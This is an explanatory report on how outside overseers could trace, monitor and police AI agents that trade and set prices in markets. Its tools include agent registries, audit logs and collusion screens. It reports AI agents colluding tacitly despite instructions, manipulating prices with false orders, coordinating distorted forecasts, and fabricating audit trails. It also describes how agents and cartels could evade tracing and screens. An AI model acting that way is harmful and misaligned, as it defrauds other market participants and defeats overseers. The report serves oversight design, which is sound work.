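# Third-party monitoring and policing of AI agents in markets

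## Markets run by AI agents and the outsiders who might police them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act, for example by placing an order, without someone approving each step. A market is AI-mediated when AI agents do a substantial share of its searching, pricing, bargaining or trading. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it buys or sells for. The market operator is the body that runs the venue, such as an exchange or an online marketplace.

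Agents can harm people who are not part of a deal. For example, sellers' agents may keep prices high, and a trading agent may place orders that mislead everyone else about demand. Third-party monitoring means that someone other than an agent's principal, developer or trading partner observes its conduct. Policing adds the power to stop, penalise or exclude. An overseer is any body or system that watches agents to act on their conduct or report it.

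### Where agents trade in 2026

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists ordering groceries and booking flights among its uses. Retail brokers then let agents handle investments. Moomoo opened agentic trading in April 2026. On 27 May, Robinhood, a larger US broker, began letting customers connect an outside agent to a separate brokerage account or to a virtual credit card with a spending limit.

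Robinhood's figures are the most detailed. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information, and about 150,000 by late September, according to Parkiet's *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*. On a 27 October call, the company told investors that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

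Agentic accounts are a tiny part of Robinhood's business. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers and $383.2 billion in assets in its operating data for October. Based on the September count of accounts, about one customer in 190 has an agentic account, and these accounts hold roughly one dollar in 1,500. The average balance is about $1,700, which fits The Information's remark that customers mostly use the accounts to experiment.

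Balances may understate the agents' role in trading, though, because an agent that trades all day buys and sells far more stock than it holds. Moomoo's US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute some 20% of his firm's trading volume by the end of 2026. This is a forecast by someone selling the product. If it came true, Moomoo's order flow could fairly be called "AI-mediated", a label that Robinhood's asset figures do not yet support.

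*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises two small trials of marketplaces in which agents trade for people. In Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 people, who ended at 0.55 on a measure based on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Most of the shortfall (85%) arose because the agents represented people's preferences imprecisely. In Project Deal, the same bicycle sold for $38 when Anthropic's Haiku model was the seller and $65 when its more capable Opus model was. Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale, so people with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed their disadvantage.

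### Who is watching

Suppose an online marketplace has 1,000 seller agents that set prices. Twenty of them are the only sellers of a certain phone charger, and they act together to keep its price high. An outside body wants to stop them. If competition would bring the price down to $20, but the twenty agents hold it at $22 and each sells 500 chargers a month, buyers overpay by $20,000 a month.

The agent's principal or developer does first-party monitoring, as when a shop owner reads her pricing agent's log or a Robinhood customer approves each trade. (Parkiet notes that approval is on by default in the broker's in-app version and that customers can switch it off.) Second-party monitoring comes from the other side of the deal or from the venue, such as a buyer who compares prices or a marketplace that reviews its sellers. Third parties include regulators, auditors, researchers, competitors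 and consumer bodies, and any of them could use another AI agent to do the monitoring. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the 2026 supervisory report from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, treats AI agents as a new risk area and recommends that brokers track what agents do. FINRA would then rely on records that the brokers keep.

The market operator is hard to classify because it neither buys nor sells the charger but may still profit from the inflated price. If it takes a 10% commission, that price brings it an extra $2,000 a month for as long as sales hold up. If shoppers start leaving for a cheaper marketplace, it has a strong reason to break up the group of twenty. Its interest depends on how it earns money and how easily customers can go elsewhere, and both can change even if the sellers' conduct does not. It is safer to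 count the operator as a second party by default, and as an outsider only where it gains nothing from the conduct in question.

Brokers are in a similar position. Robinhood (2026) said in its launch statement of 27 May that its support staff can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent then did. Few outsiders will see that much. The company offers the review for resolving disputes and for trades or payments that look wrong, which protects its customer. Neither the company nor the customer would have reason to ask for a review of a trade that enriched the customer at a stranger's expense.

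Outside monitors can also have bad incentives. Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market, where people trade on whether an event will happen, with a monitor whose reports helped to settle the contracts. When the simulated sponsor paid the monitor per report, the record filled with repeat reports and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run. This is one stylised simulation of a different kind of monitoring, but it is a reason not to assume that monitors are reliable just because they have no part in the deal.

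### Why the parties to a deal leave the harm alone

Each buyer of a charger loses $2, which is not worth an afternoon of investigating even if she suspects something. Each seller gains $1,000 a month, so nobody in the transaction has both the knowledge and the motive to complain.

The twenty may be colluding tacitly, which means keeping prices high or dividing up a market without an explicit agreement. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey research in which independent pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory games and in real markets. One explanation they report is that the algorithms explore too little. A program that learns prices by trial and error has to keep trying low ones to find out whether undercutting rivals is profitable. If competing programs all stop trying low prices too early, they can settle at a high price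 without communicating.

Many of these programs were simpler than today's agents. Chen and colleagues cite newer work in which agents built on reasoning language models colluded tacitly in pricing games even when instructed not to. If that holds outside the laboratory, an honest principal's instruction to compete is weak protection. The developer is not a dependable check either. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which competing sellers buy agents from the same firm because those agents keep prices high.

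Kolt uses the economics and law of delegation to analyse AI agents from the principal's side. A principal knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, has to leave it some discretion, and cannot be sure that it will stay loyal. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. It is unclear which methods the user has authorised and how the user would find out which ones the agent chose. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that they may fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to settle who is liable.

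An agent's loyalty to its principal does not protect people outside the deal, and can make things worse for them. A perfectly loyal agent might reach its profit target through collusion, by matching its rivals' high prices; through fraud, by posting fake reviews; or through manipulation, by placing large orders to move a price and then cancelling them. In each case the principal keeps the money and somebody else bears the loss. Most principals will pay for better alignment between themselves and their agents, but that does not prevent these harms.

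### What agents change, and what they do not

The most obvious changes AI agents bring to markets are in speed and volume. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure, quoted by The Decoder, that agents' strategies can move fast and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time." The customer who owns the account may be too slow to intervene. An outside body that hears of the conduct a month later will certainly be too late to stop it and will have to work from records.

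It matters at least as much that many agents are copies of the same model. Users of Robinhood's in-app agents choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*), so a quirk in one model could appear in many accounts on the same day. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' mistakes need not distort market prices if each customer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, so their mistakes could affect prices across the market. Hadfield and Koh also note that programs able to read each other's source code can make their cooperation conditional on what they read, which human traders cannot do. In theory, this sustains cooperation even in a single encounter, and such cooperation among rival sellers would be a cartel.

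Intent is harder to establish when an AI agent makes the trade. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the example of an executive who holds £250,000 of her employer's shares in a £1 million portfolio and tells an agent to keep them below 25% of the total. She moves £200,000 of cash to an account the agent does not monitor. The shares now make up 31% of the portfolio it monitors, so it sells some. Moving the cash for unrelated reasons is not in itself insider dealing, but it may well be if she had learned that next week's results would be bad and moved it to trigger the sale. The market's records show the same trade in both cases.

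The commentary concedes that an old-fashioned trading formula would raise the same difficulty. Broad mandates, such as managing the exposure "prudently", are newer, and under them people influence the agent's decisions through its data and the limits it works within. The twenty charger sellers raise a similar problem, because cartel cases have traditionally depended on proof of an agreement, and there may be none here.

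Someone still chooses the agent and receives the profit, so there is still a person or firm to penalise. According to the Mondaq commentary, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined a former Wizz Air executive £123,500 in 2024 for offences that included trading his company's shares during closed periods. No AI was involved, but the same rules would bind an executive who used an agent.

### Simpler arrangements

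Several arrangements might make a permanent outside overseer unnecessary. The law could simply hold principals liable for whatever their agents do. Robinhood's terms already make customers answerable for every trade, including those an agent places without asking. The principal picks the agent, sets its goal and keeps the proceeds, and nobody has to fund surveillance. But liability depends on victims knowing they were harmed and who harmed them, and the charger buyers know neither. Alternatively, operators could police their own venues. They hold better records than any outsider and can suspend a seller in seconds, but the commission they earn may make them reluctant to act. A venue could also certify agents before it lets them in. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* proposes that access to infrastructure such as payment systems and trading platforms should depend on verified properties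 of the agent, which could keep some dangerous agents out before they do any damage. Collusion is hard to catch through certification, because each of the twenty agents might pass a test on its own. Donnat's framework partly allows for this, since it attributes systemic risk to the combination of an agent's design and its access, rather than to either alone.

### From trace to review

To stop the twenty, the outside body has to complete five tasks in order: trace, detect, decide, sanction and review. Somebody has to do most of the same work under the simpler arrangements too.

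Tracing means linking each price to the agent that set it and to the person or organisation responsible for that agent. Twenty accounts might belong to twenty shops or to a single owner. Proposed "know-your-agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks, are a form of tracing. Detecting means finding the pattern in the records of a thousand sellers. Someone then has to decide whether the pattern is misconduct, since sellers who share a supplier will also raise prices together when the supplier does. The sanction has to leave the twenty worse off than if they had competed. Review gives a seller whom the overseer wrongly shut out, or a buyer whose complaint was not acted on, a way to get the decision changed.

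A penalty requires every task to succeed, so weakness in one reduces the effect of the others. Suppose tracing, detection, decision and sanction each succeed four times in five, independently of one another. Then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, and the penalty reaches about eight cases in twenty. Perfecting detection alone raises that only to about ten.

In practice, the order is looser than the list suggests. A regulator may well notice the prices first and only then ask whose agents set them. By then it may be impossible to find out, unless somebody recorded the agents' identities when they entered the market.

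## Tracing actions to agents and responsible people

At 10:31:07 an AI agent enters an order to buy 50,000 shares in a small company at $10.00. Other traders take it as a sign of demand, and the price rises by two cents. A different account sells 9,000 shares at $10.02, and at 10:31:09 the agent cancels its order. There may be nothing wrong if two strangers control the accounts, but if one person controls both, she has probably made an extra $180 by misleading the market, and her agent can repeat this all day. The trades look the same in both cases, so an overseer has to find out who controls each account.

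### From the order back to a person

Before an agent places any orders, someone registers it along with its principal, the person or firm responsible for it. The registry gives the agent an identifier and links it to the principal, typically with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign every order. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the exact text of the order, so nobody without the private key can forge or alter an order undetected. The exchange timestamps and stores each order. If an overseer becomes suspicious, it sends the agent's identifier to the registry, which checks that the overseer is authorized to ask and returns the principal's name.

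In the example, the overseer would ask about two identifiers. If both requests return the same name, the overseer has a strong case. Two different names are less conclusive, because they might belong to a married couple or to a company and its director.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that markets lack a registration step for AI agents. To sue, a claimant needs the defendant's name and an address for the legal papers. Companies provide both when they register with a state, so the claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Early agents such as Operator made users enter their own name and card details for each purchase, which linked every transaction to a responsible person. An agent that acts alone for several days may make transactions without any such name attached.

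Lawmakers would still have to decide whom to name in the register. They could hold either the user or the developer of the underlying model strictly liable. Hadfield thinks lawmakers may eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own right, in which case the register would have to link each agent to its assets.

Hadfield's proposal relies on the people who deal with agents to enforce it. They would have a legal duty to check that an agent's registration was valid, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. In the example, the broker that passes on the order would be the natural party to make this check. Revoking an agent's registration would then act as an off-switch, because nobody could lawfully do business with the agent. She notes that the United States has no registration scheme specifically for AI, while China has schemes for algorithms and chatbots.

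Private companies could run such registries, and some are exploring it. Hadfield objects that a private scheme can govern only its own members and the parties to a transaction, and the traders misled by the false buy order are neither. For third-party harm, this is the strongest reason to have a public register, but it is a legal argument that nobody has yet tested on a working registry of agents.

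### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available tools into agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It mostly assumes that a "deployer", a company that runs the agent and offers it to users, can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The paper describes possible designs without testing them, and it does not recommend adopting them immediately.

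An identifier can show only that some AI agent was involved, or it can single out one running copy of an agent. Its designers have to choose which actions carry it and who can see it. For example, they might require it for purchases but not web searches, and show it to the bank but not the seller. The identifier can also point to an "agent card", which lists the underlying model and its test results, the copy's tools and permissions, and the people and companies involved. If victims reported a scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

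Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can block or pause them. The deployer need not store anything, which matters to business customers who do not want their prompts on someone else's server. But the monitor must recognise the problem immediately. That works for clear rules, such as a spending cap, but less well for actions that look wrong only in combination. Chan and colleagues suggest using identifiers to link the behaviour of several agents and look for possible signs of collusion, such as correlated price movements. They also suggest letting a deployer pause an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, as banks do with suspicious card payments.

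Activity logs store selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events. The deployer's log might include the instruction that led to the buy order. The exchange's log has the order and the cancellation but not the instruction. An investigator needs both logs to establish intent, but they may not be kept for long. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept logs for 72 hours. An overseer who heard about the 10:31 order a week later would find only the exchange's log. Chan and colleagues argue that, for harms that develop slowly, logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone.

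### A number plate for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design in which each agent gets a pseudonymous identifier from a third-party registry. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals little to a passer-by, but the registry can connect it to a legal person. Publishing every principal's name would make tracing easy, but it would also show everyone what everyone else's agents were doing. The design came from an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry.

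The agent also has a profile at the registry. The standard fields would be the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who authorised it, and a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's provider, its underlying models and the tests they have been through. Other fields depend on the industry. A counterparty can ignore the profile, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular fields. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release them only through a legal process after the agent caused harm.

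Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new law or government body, since industry could begin with existing and proposed standards. That makes it easier to start, but it leaves policing weak because verification is optional. The buyer on the other side of a manipulated trade has no particular reason to ask for it, and an owner who planned to manipulate the market could leave their agent unregistered and deal with people who did not check. The legal duty in Hadfield's own proposal would fix this, but it would require the legislation that the workshop's design avoids.

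A car has one number plate wherever it goes, but the proposal calls its agent identifiers "pairwise", which in existing login standards means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user. If agents' identifiers work like those logins, a manipulator's agent would have one number at the exchange where it places the false order and another at the exchange where it sells. This would protect its owner from companies that might pool their data to profile her, but only the registry could discover that both numbers belong to the same agent. An overseer would therefore need the right to ask the registry which identifiers are linked, as well as the names behind them.

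### Where tracing fails

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not who used it. If three colleagues share one trading login, or a customer gives an agent her own password, the exchange records the account holder but cannot tell who or what placed the order. Agents that operate a web browser are harder to identify because they can click through a page as a person would, without disclosing that they are software. Chan and colleagues suggest tests that distinguish software from people, or proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but concede that agents may forge or steal identity documents. Brokers can reduce the problem by giving the agent a separate account with its own credentials, as Robinhood does.

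Agents can also start other agents. A customer's registered agent might hand the trading to a second, which starts a third to watch prices. In 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Each agent's identifier could record which agent started it, but somebody has to make the entry at every hand-off. If 95% of hand-offs were recorded, roughly one in five traces through four hand-offs would fail (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%). Stopping the first agent also might not stop the others.

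Copying creates the opposite problem, in which several agents share one identity. Two copies that hold the same private key produce equally valid signatures, so a log may show one agent trading in two places at once. An owner can also swap the underlying model while keeping the identifier. This doesn't matter if the overseer only wants to know whom to fine, but it makes the record useless for learning how the agent behaves, because the record mixes the behavior of two models. Hadfield and colleagues ask for identifiers that follow an agent's genealogy as it is copied, split and merged, whether it lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not say how a registry would keep up with the shortest-lived agents.

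Even a complete trace can leave responsibility in dispute. One company may have trained the model, a second may have written the software that gives it tools and memory, and a third may have run it for a user who gave a careless instruction. The agent card can list all four, but how to divide the blame among them is a legal question.

Some agents have no deployer because their owners download a model and run it on their own machines. Chan and colleagues see two ways outsiders could still exert some control over these agents. Companies that rent out computing power may notice very large deployments, and the services that agents need can refuse any agent without an identifier. The second option looks more promising for share trading, where nearly every order has to pass through a broker, than for online marketplaces, where an agent can open a seller's account and pass for a human shopkeeper.

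Finally, the evidence may be split between two venues. If the false order goes to one exchange and the sale to another, the first sees only an ordinary cancellation and the second only an ordinary sale. Even if both keep perfect logs, neither has a reason to contact the registry unless someone can combine those logs.

### Logs that reveal later changes

An overseer that relies on a venue's log also faces the risk that someone will edit it. An append-only log allows new entries but no changes to old ones. To make violations detectable, the log keeper computes a digest for each entry, a short code derived from the entry's contents and the previous digest. Each digest therefore depends on all the entries before it as well as its own.

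A toy version computes each digest by multiplying the number of shares, in thousands, by 7, adding 3 times the previous digest, and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Shares (thousands) | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent's buy order | 50 | 7 × 50 + 3 × 0 = 350 | 50 |
| 2. Sale by the other account | 9 | 7 × 9 + 3 × 50 = 213 | 13 |
| 3. Buy order cancelled | 50 | 7 × 50 + 3 × 13 = 389 | 89 |

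Suppose an employee at the exchange wants to hide most of the profit and changes the sale from 9,000 shares to 1,000. The second digest becomes 57, because 7 × 1 + 3 × 50 = 157. The third becomes 21, because 7 × 50 + 3 × 57 = 521, even though the employee didn't change the third entry. An overseer who received the original third digest, 89, on the day can see that the log no longer matches it.

The outside copy is essential because the employee can instantly recalculate the whole chain, making the altered log consistent with itself. Only someone who kept the old final digest can detect the change, so the exchange has to send out its digests regularly and promptly. The toy formula is far too weak for real use because changing 9 to 109 would leave the second digest at 13. Real systems use functions with so many possible outputs that finding a second entry with the same digest is practically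 impossible.

A chain of digests does not show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the exchange's clock was wrong, or the agent recorded "hedging" as its reason for a manipulative order, the log preserves the false entry. The chain also does not reveal an order that nobody logged. To find one, the overseer needs to compare the log with a second record of the same events, such as the broker's.

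### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The closest working precedent is a database of orders in US shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, told the exchanges and FINRA to build it in 2012. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices had collapsed and recovered within minutes, and investigators had to piece together what happened from many firms' separate records.

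The Consolidated Audit Trail covers orders across separate venues. Brokers and exchanges report when each order arrives, where it goes next, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it. Staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can search the data for regulatory purposes, but brokers cannot look up each other's customers. Because each customer has one code across all brokers, a search should show whether one customer was behind both the false order and the sale, even if she used two brokers. However, the SEC designed the trail around customers, so it would lead to her and not necessarily to the software that made the decision.

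Running the Consolidated Audit Trail has cost more than $200 million a year. Exchanges and brokers have long fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost. Privacy has been just as contentious. Critics object to the government collecting the trades of millions of people it does not suspect of anything, and fear what a hacker could do with the data. In response, the SEC dropped the requirement to report social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and names, addresses and birth years for most individuals in February 2025. The remaining record worked much like a number plate, with a code that linked a person's accounts and a broker who knew her name.

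Regulators can also identify only the traders large enough to matter. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US markets in futures and similar contracts, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size, as Chan and colleagues report. It uses this information to add up each trader's positions across accounts and brokers. The two American systems suggest that outsiders can trace orders across venues on a large scale, but they developed in markets with licensed brokers and decades of record-keeping rules, which a marketplace for phone chargers lacks.

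### What the law already requires

In published remarks, the CFTC emphasises that the law's bans on fraud, manipulation and disruptive trading cover any person who takes part in its markets, whether registered or not. A trader who lets an agent place her orders is therefore still subject to these bans, and the difficulty is identifying her. Registered firms may also have a duty to supervise their internal activities.

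"Know-your-agent" checks would address that difficulty when an agent enters a market. A broker or marketplace would ask who the agent's principal is, what the agent may do and which model it uses. These are largely the fields in Hadfield and colleagues' agent profile. Hadfield and colleagues also propose stricter checks for riskier activities, so that an agent opening a bank account would have to show more than one buying groceries.

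Checking identities when agents enter a market reveals little about how they will behave afterwards. The manipulator in the example could easily pass the check under her own name, with two properly registered agents. The check helps later, when someone notices the trades and can trace them to her through the names already on file.

### Who should see the records

An experiment with a simulated labour market suggests that publishing all this information so that everyone can watch everyone else has a drawback. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a system called Diagon in which 25 agents from five model families hired each other for tasks. Agents posted jobs, submitted sealed bids and judged the finished work. The agent that posted a job then paid between half and all of the agreed price, and the payment went into both parties' public histories.

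Liu and colleagues found that 86% of trades were between agents from different families when agents couldn't see which family they were dealing with, but only 67% when they could. Each family had five agents, so an agent choosing among its 24 possible partners at random would pick one from another family 83% of the time. The agents had therefore traded across families about as often as chance would predict, and showing the family label made them favour their own family.

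The label was also a poor guide to quality. An agent's family affected how it bid, chose and paid, but agents of every family handed the actual work to one of the same three Claude models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the split destroyed gains from specialisation. They ran this condition only once, compared with three runs of the baseline, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In the baseline market, agents with better reputations tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), and agents' histories gave others some basis for choosing a partner. This does not prove that reputation caused the wealth, but it does suggest showing counterparties an agent's record of past conduct and being more careful about disclosing its underlying model. Hadfield and colleagues' profile includes the underlying model among the fields a counterparty might request. Diagon's results are a reason to reserve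 that field for overseers unless the counterparty has a specific need for it.

Visibility can also help agents coordinate, although the direct evidence is weak. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, simulated groups of forecasters who each report the probability of an event, such as a network attack, to a coordinator that combines their reports. Wang varied how many of the others' reports each forecaster could see before submitting its own. Under one rule that rewarded each forecaster for what it added to the group's accuracy, groups that saw no reports missed no events, while groups of ten that saw every report missed 9% to 12% as many events as they would have with honest reports. Wang attributes this to the forecasters using the reports they saw to coordinate their distortions.

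Each forecaster's distortion shrank as it saw more, from over 0.4 to under 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even the fully informed groups missed far fewer events than honest ones would have. A group that always raises the alarm misses nothing, so a low number of misses may come with many false alarms. Under another common rule, which scores each forecaster only on its own error, visibility made no difference. The forecasters were not trading with anyone, so the simulation shows at most that what agents can see of one another may change how they behave when their rewards depend on the group.

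The better case against full publication comes from ordinary cartel economics. Cartels are unstable partly because members can offer secret discounts, and publication removes that possibility. Each of the twenty charger sellers makes an extra $1,000 a month by charging $22 instead of $20. Suppose one of them quietly offers bulk buyers a price of $21 and triples its sales. It now makes an extra $1,500 a month, so it has a good reason to keep cheating until the others find out. If a public record shows every sale with the seller's identity, they find out the same day, and the seller gains only about $17 from cheating before everyone cuts prices.

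If an overseer keeps the same record confidential, the cheater's discount stays secret and the overseer can still investigate the other nineteen. Chan and colleagues offer a useful way to set the terms of access. A body might receive only totals, individual records without names, or records with names. It might be allowed to search everything, run only approved searches, or have to justify each request for particular records. For the charger market, researchers and buyers could receive monthly averages, while a competition authority could search individual prices and ask an independent adjudicator to release names.

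Chan and colleagues point out that agents may need to see each other's identifiers for anyone to spot problems that arise between them. For example, a buyer's agent might reasonably need to check whether three apparently independent bids come from one owner. A registry could confirm or deny this without revealing the owner's name.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the cost of entry

Records about someone's agent are largely records about that person. If an agent shops, invests and books travel, its logs cover much of its owner's life, and a deployer can search them far more easily than anyone could follow the owner around. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. Pseudonyms help against casual snooping, and collecting less data leaves less to leak, but a long enough series of purchases can identify a person without a name. A registry that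 can reveal who is behind an agent to a court is also a target for hackers, which is a reason to store names and activity logs in different places.

For businesses, the concern is more often secrecy. A trading firm's logs reveal its strategy, which would be valuable to a rival. Discussing the registration of AI models rather than agents, Hadfield responds that tax authorities see confidential accounts without making them public. The comparison holds as long as the overseer keeps its staff and systems secure. Deployers can also address part of the concern by monitoring in real time and storing little, although this leaves less evidence for later investigations.

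Identification requirements may also keep people out of the market. If exchanges accept only agents from certified deployers, users have to choose among those deployers, who may log too much or not support the user's language. Small developers may be unable to afford certification. Chan and colleagues suggest free, automatic certificates modelled on those of Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that helped make encrypted websites standard. They also suggest that standards could start out voluntary, with courts counting compliance in the user's favour when assessing liability. Screening for agents also burdens ordinary people, who will sometimes have to prove that they are human.

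Exempting small operators is the simplest way to limit these burdens, and it works well for privacy, but it can fail completely to protect against collusion. At $22 a charger, each of the twenty sellers takes in $11,000 a month. A marketplace that required identification only from sellers with monthly sales above $15,000 would exempt them all, even though they sell $220,000 worth together and control the entire supply. Combining the sales of accounts with the same owner would catch one person running all twenty shops if the marketplace already knew who owned them, but it would still miss twenty separate owners. A threshold based on the group's share of sales in one product would include them, but it would also require honest small sellers of the same charger to register.

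## Detecting misconduct from market records

Suppose the marketplace has registered the twenty charger sellers, and its records show that these separate businesses have all charged $22 for six months. An overseer has to find out why. Chargers may have become more expensive to make, there may be too few of them, or the sellers may be avoiding competition. Buyers pay $22 in each case, but only the last could be misconduct.

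### What an outsider can infer

Market records typically contain prices, quantities and times. An outsider can use these to work out which seller changed its price first, how quickly the others followed and how many sales a discount brought in. The records don't include what the sellers paid for their chargers or what they told their agents to do.

| Reason for the $22 price | Likely pattern in the market records | Further evidence needed |
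|---|---|---|
| Higher costs | Everyone who uses the same supplier raises prices, including sellers in other marketplaces | Supplier invoices |
| Scarcity | Sellers run out, and the price falls when new stock arrives | Stock levels and delivery times |
| Tacit collusion | The price stays at $22 despite ample stock, and rivals respond to any discount | Costs, and how the agents would react to a price cut |
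| Explicit agreement | Possibly the same as for tacit collusion | Messages, instructions or shared pricing software |

The last two rows may look identical in the records, but the law treats them differently. Hartline, Long and Zhang explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that US courts now require evidence of an express agreement, and that tacit collusion alone does not violate the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law. An overseer could therefore lose in court even after showing that the twenty sellers were keeping prices high.

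Inside access can supply evidence that market records lack. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) discusses the US Justice Department's lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. The department alleges that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. Rent records might show that rents moved together, but not what information the landlords had shared.

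With AI agents, an investigator might ask for the principal's instructions, messages between agents, and the agents' reasoning records and code. An instruction to match the other nineteen sellers' prices would be strong evidence in the charger case. Code is less useful if the agent runs on a neural network, because reading it reveals little about how the agent will behave. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted. These records can also be faked. Mondaq summarises a report warning that AI could fabricate audit trails, emails and transaction histories to conceal financial crime. Investigators therefore need to check the records against a second source, such as the marketplace's own sales data, as they would with a venue's log.

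Market records are more informative about manipulation, because the exchange's log includes the harmful act itself. A single cancelled order is unremarkable, but if one of a trader's agents cancels a large buy order within two seconds of a sale by her other agent 200 times in a week, she will struggle to give an innocent explanation.

### Screens for suspicious patterns

A screen is a statistical test that picks out suspicious patterns for investigation. The simplest kind looks for concentration, since a few large sellers can coordinate more easily than many small ones. A common measure squares each seller's percentage share of sales and adds up the results. A market with a single seller scores 10,000. The twenty charger sellers have 5% each, so their market scores 20 × 5² = 500, which would normally suggest healthy competition. If one person secretly owned all twenty shops, the true score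 would be 10,000, so this screen depends on accurately tracing shops to their owners.

Another screen looks for synchronised price changes. If each seller changes its price on one day in ten, independently of the others, any two sellers will change on the same day about once in 100 days. If they do so ten times in 100 days, something is coordinating them. The cause might be a cartel, but it could also be a common supplier or the same AI model responding to the same news. The overseer could check whether the supplier's other customers changed their prices on the same days.

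Variance screens look for prices that vary much less than they used to. Competing sellers change their prices as they try discounts and respond to changes in cost, while a cartel has reason to keep an agreed price fixed. For example, if charger prices used to vary by about $1 around an average of $20, and now vary by 11 cents around $22, their typical variation has fallen from 5% of the price to 0.5%.

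AI agents can trigger a screen for unusually stable prices without colluding. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices in a simulated market with two firms. Models that trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed markup to their costs and ignored their rivals completely. Their prices were close to the competitive level but would have looked suspiciously stable. A real cartel that knew about the screen could avoid it by adding small random changes to its prices.

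Screening is easier in procurement auctions, where firms bid for contracts. The auction's rules determine who would have won at any given bid, so an investigator with all the bids can calculate what a firm would have earned by bidding differently. Hartline and colleagues cite a 2022 test of this kind, which Chassang and co-authors applied to real procurement data. If a firm could have won many more contracts and made more money by bidding 2% less, its higher bids need explaining.

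### Why most flags may be wrong

Colluders are usually a small minority, so even a good screen can flag more innocent sellers than guilty ones. If 20 of a marketplace's 1,000 sellers collude, a screen that catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of the other sellers will flag 18 guilty sellers and 49 innocent ones. Only about 27% of its flags (18 of 67) will be correct.

Catching all 20 colluders would raise the share of flagged sellers who are colluding to only 29%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% of innocent sellers would raise it to about 65%, so an overseer should usually work on false alarms first.

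The marketplace should therefore investigate a flagged business before deciding whether to suspend it. If it automatically suspended everyone the screen flagged, it would shut out 49 honest businesses and still miss two colluders. The honest businesses would need a way to challenge their suspensions, and some might lose most of their sales while they waited for a decision.

An investigator can narrow the list with little work by sorting the flags by product. The 18 correct flags all concern the same charger. If the wrong flags fall at random, a product with 20 honest sellers will have one wrong flag on average, so 18 flags for a single product stands out. But wrong flags may well cluster too, because a supplier that raises its price can make all its customers look suspicious at once. The investigator would next ask the charger sellers for their invoices to check for this.

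### Measuring what a seller gave up

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that examines each seller separately. It estimates how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices, given the prices its rivals actually charged. Economists call this missed profit "regret". A competitive seller should have little regret because it has already found roughly its best price, while a cartel member has more because it keeps passing up profitable discounts.

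The charger seller in the earlier example has a full cost of $20 per charger, including a normal profit. At a price of $22, it earns an extra profit of $1,000 a month. Cutting the price to $21 would triple its sales and raise its extra profit to $1,500 a month, so its regret from staying at $22 is at least $500 a month.

The auditor considers every rule for replacing one price with another, such as "charge $21 whenever you charged $22", and finds the most profitable. For a seller with a cost of c per unit that charges a price pₜ in each round t, the average regret over T rounds is:

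R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here σ is the replacement rule, and xₜ(p) is the number of units the seller would have sold in that round at price p. The first product is what the seller would have earned under the rule, and the second is what it actually earned.

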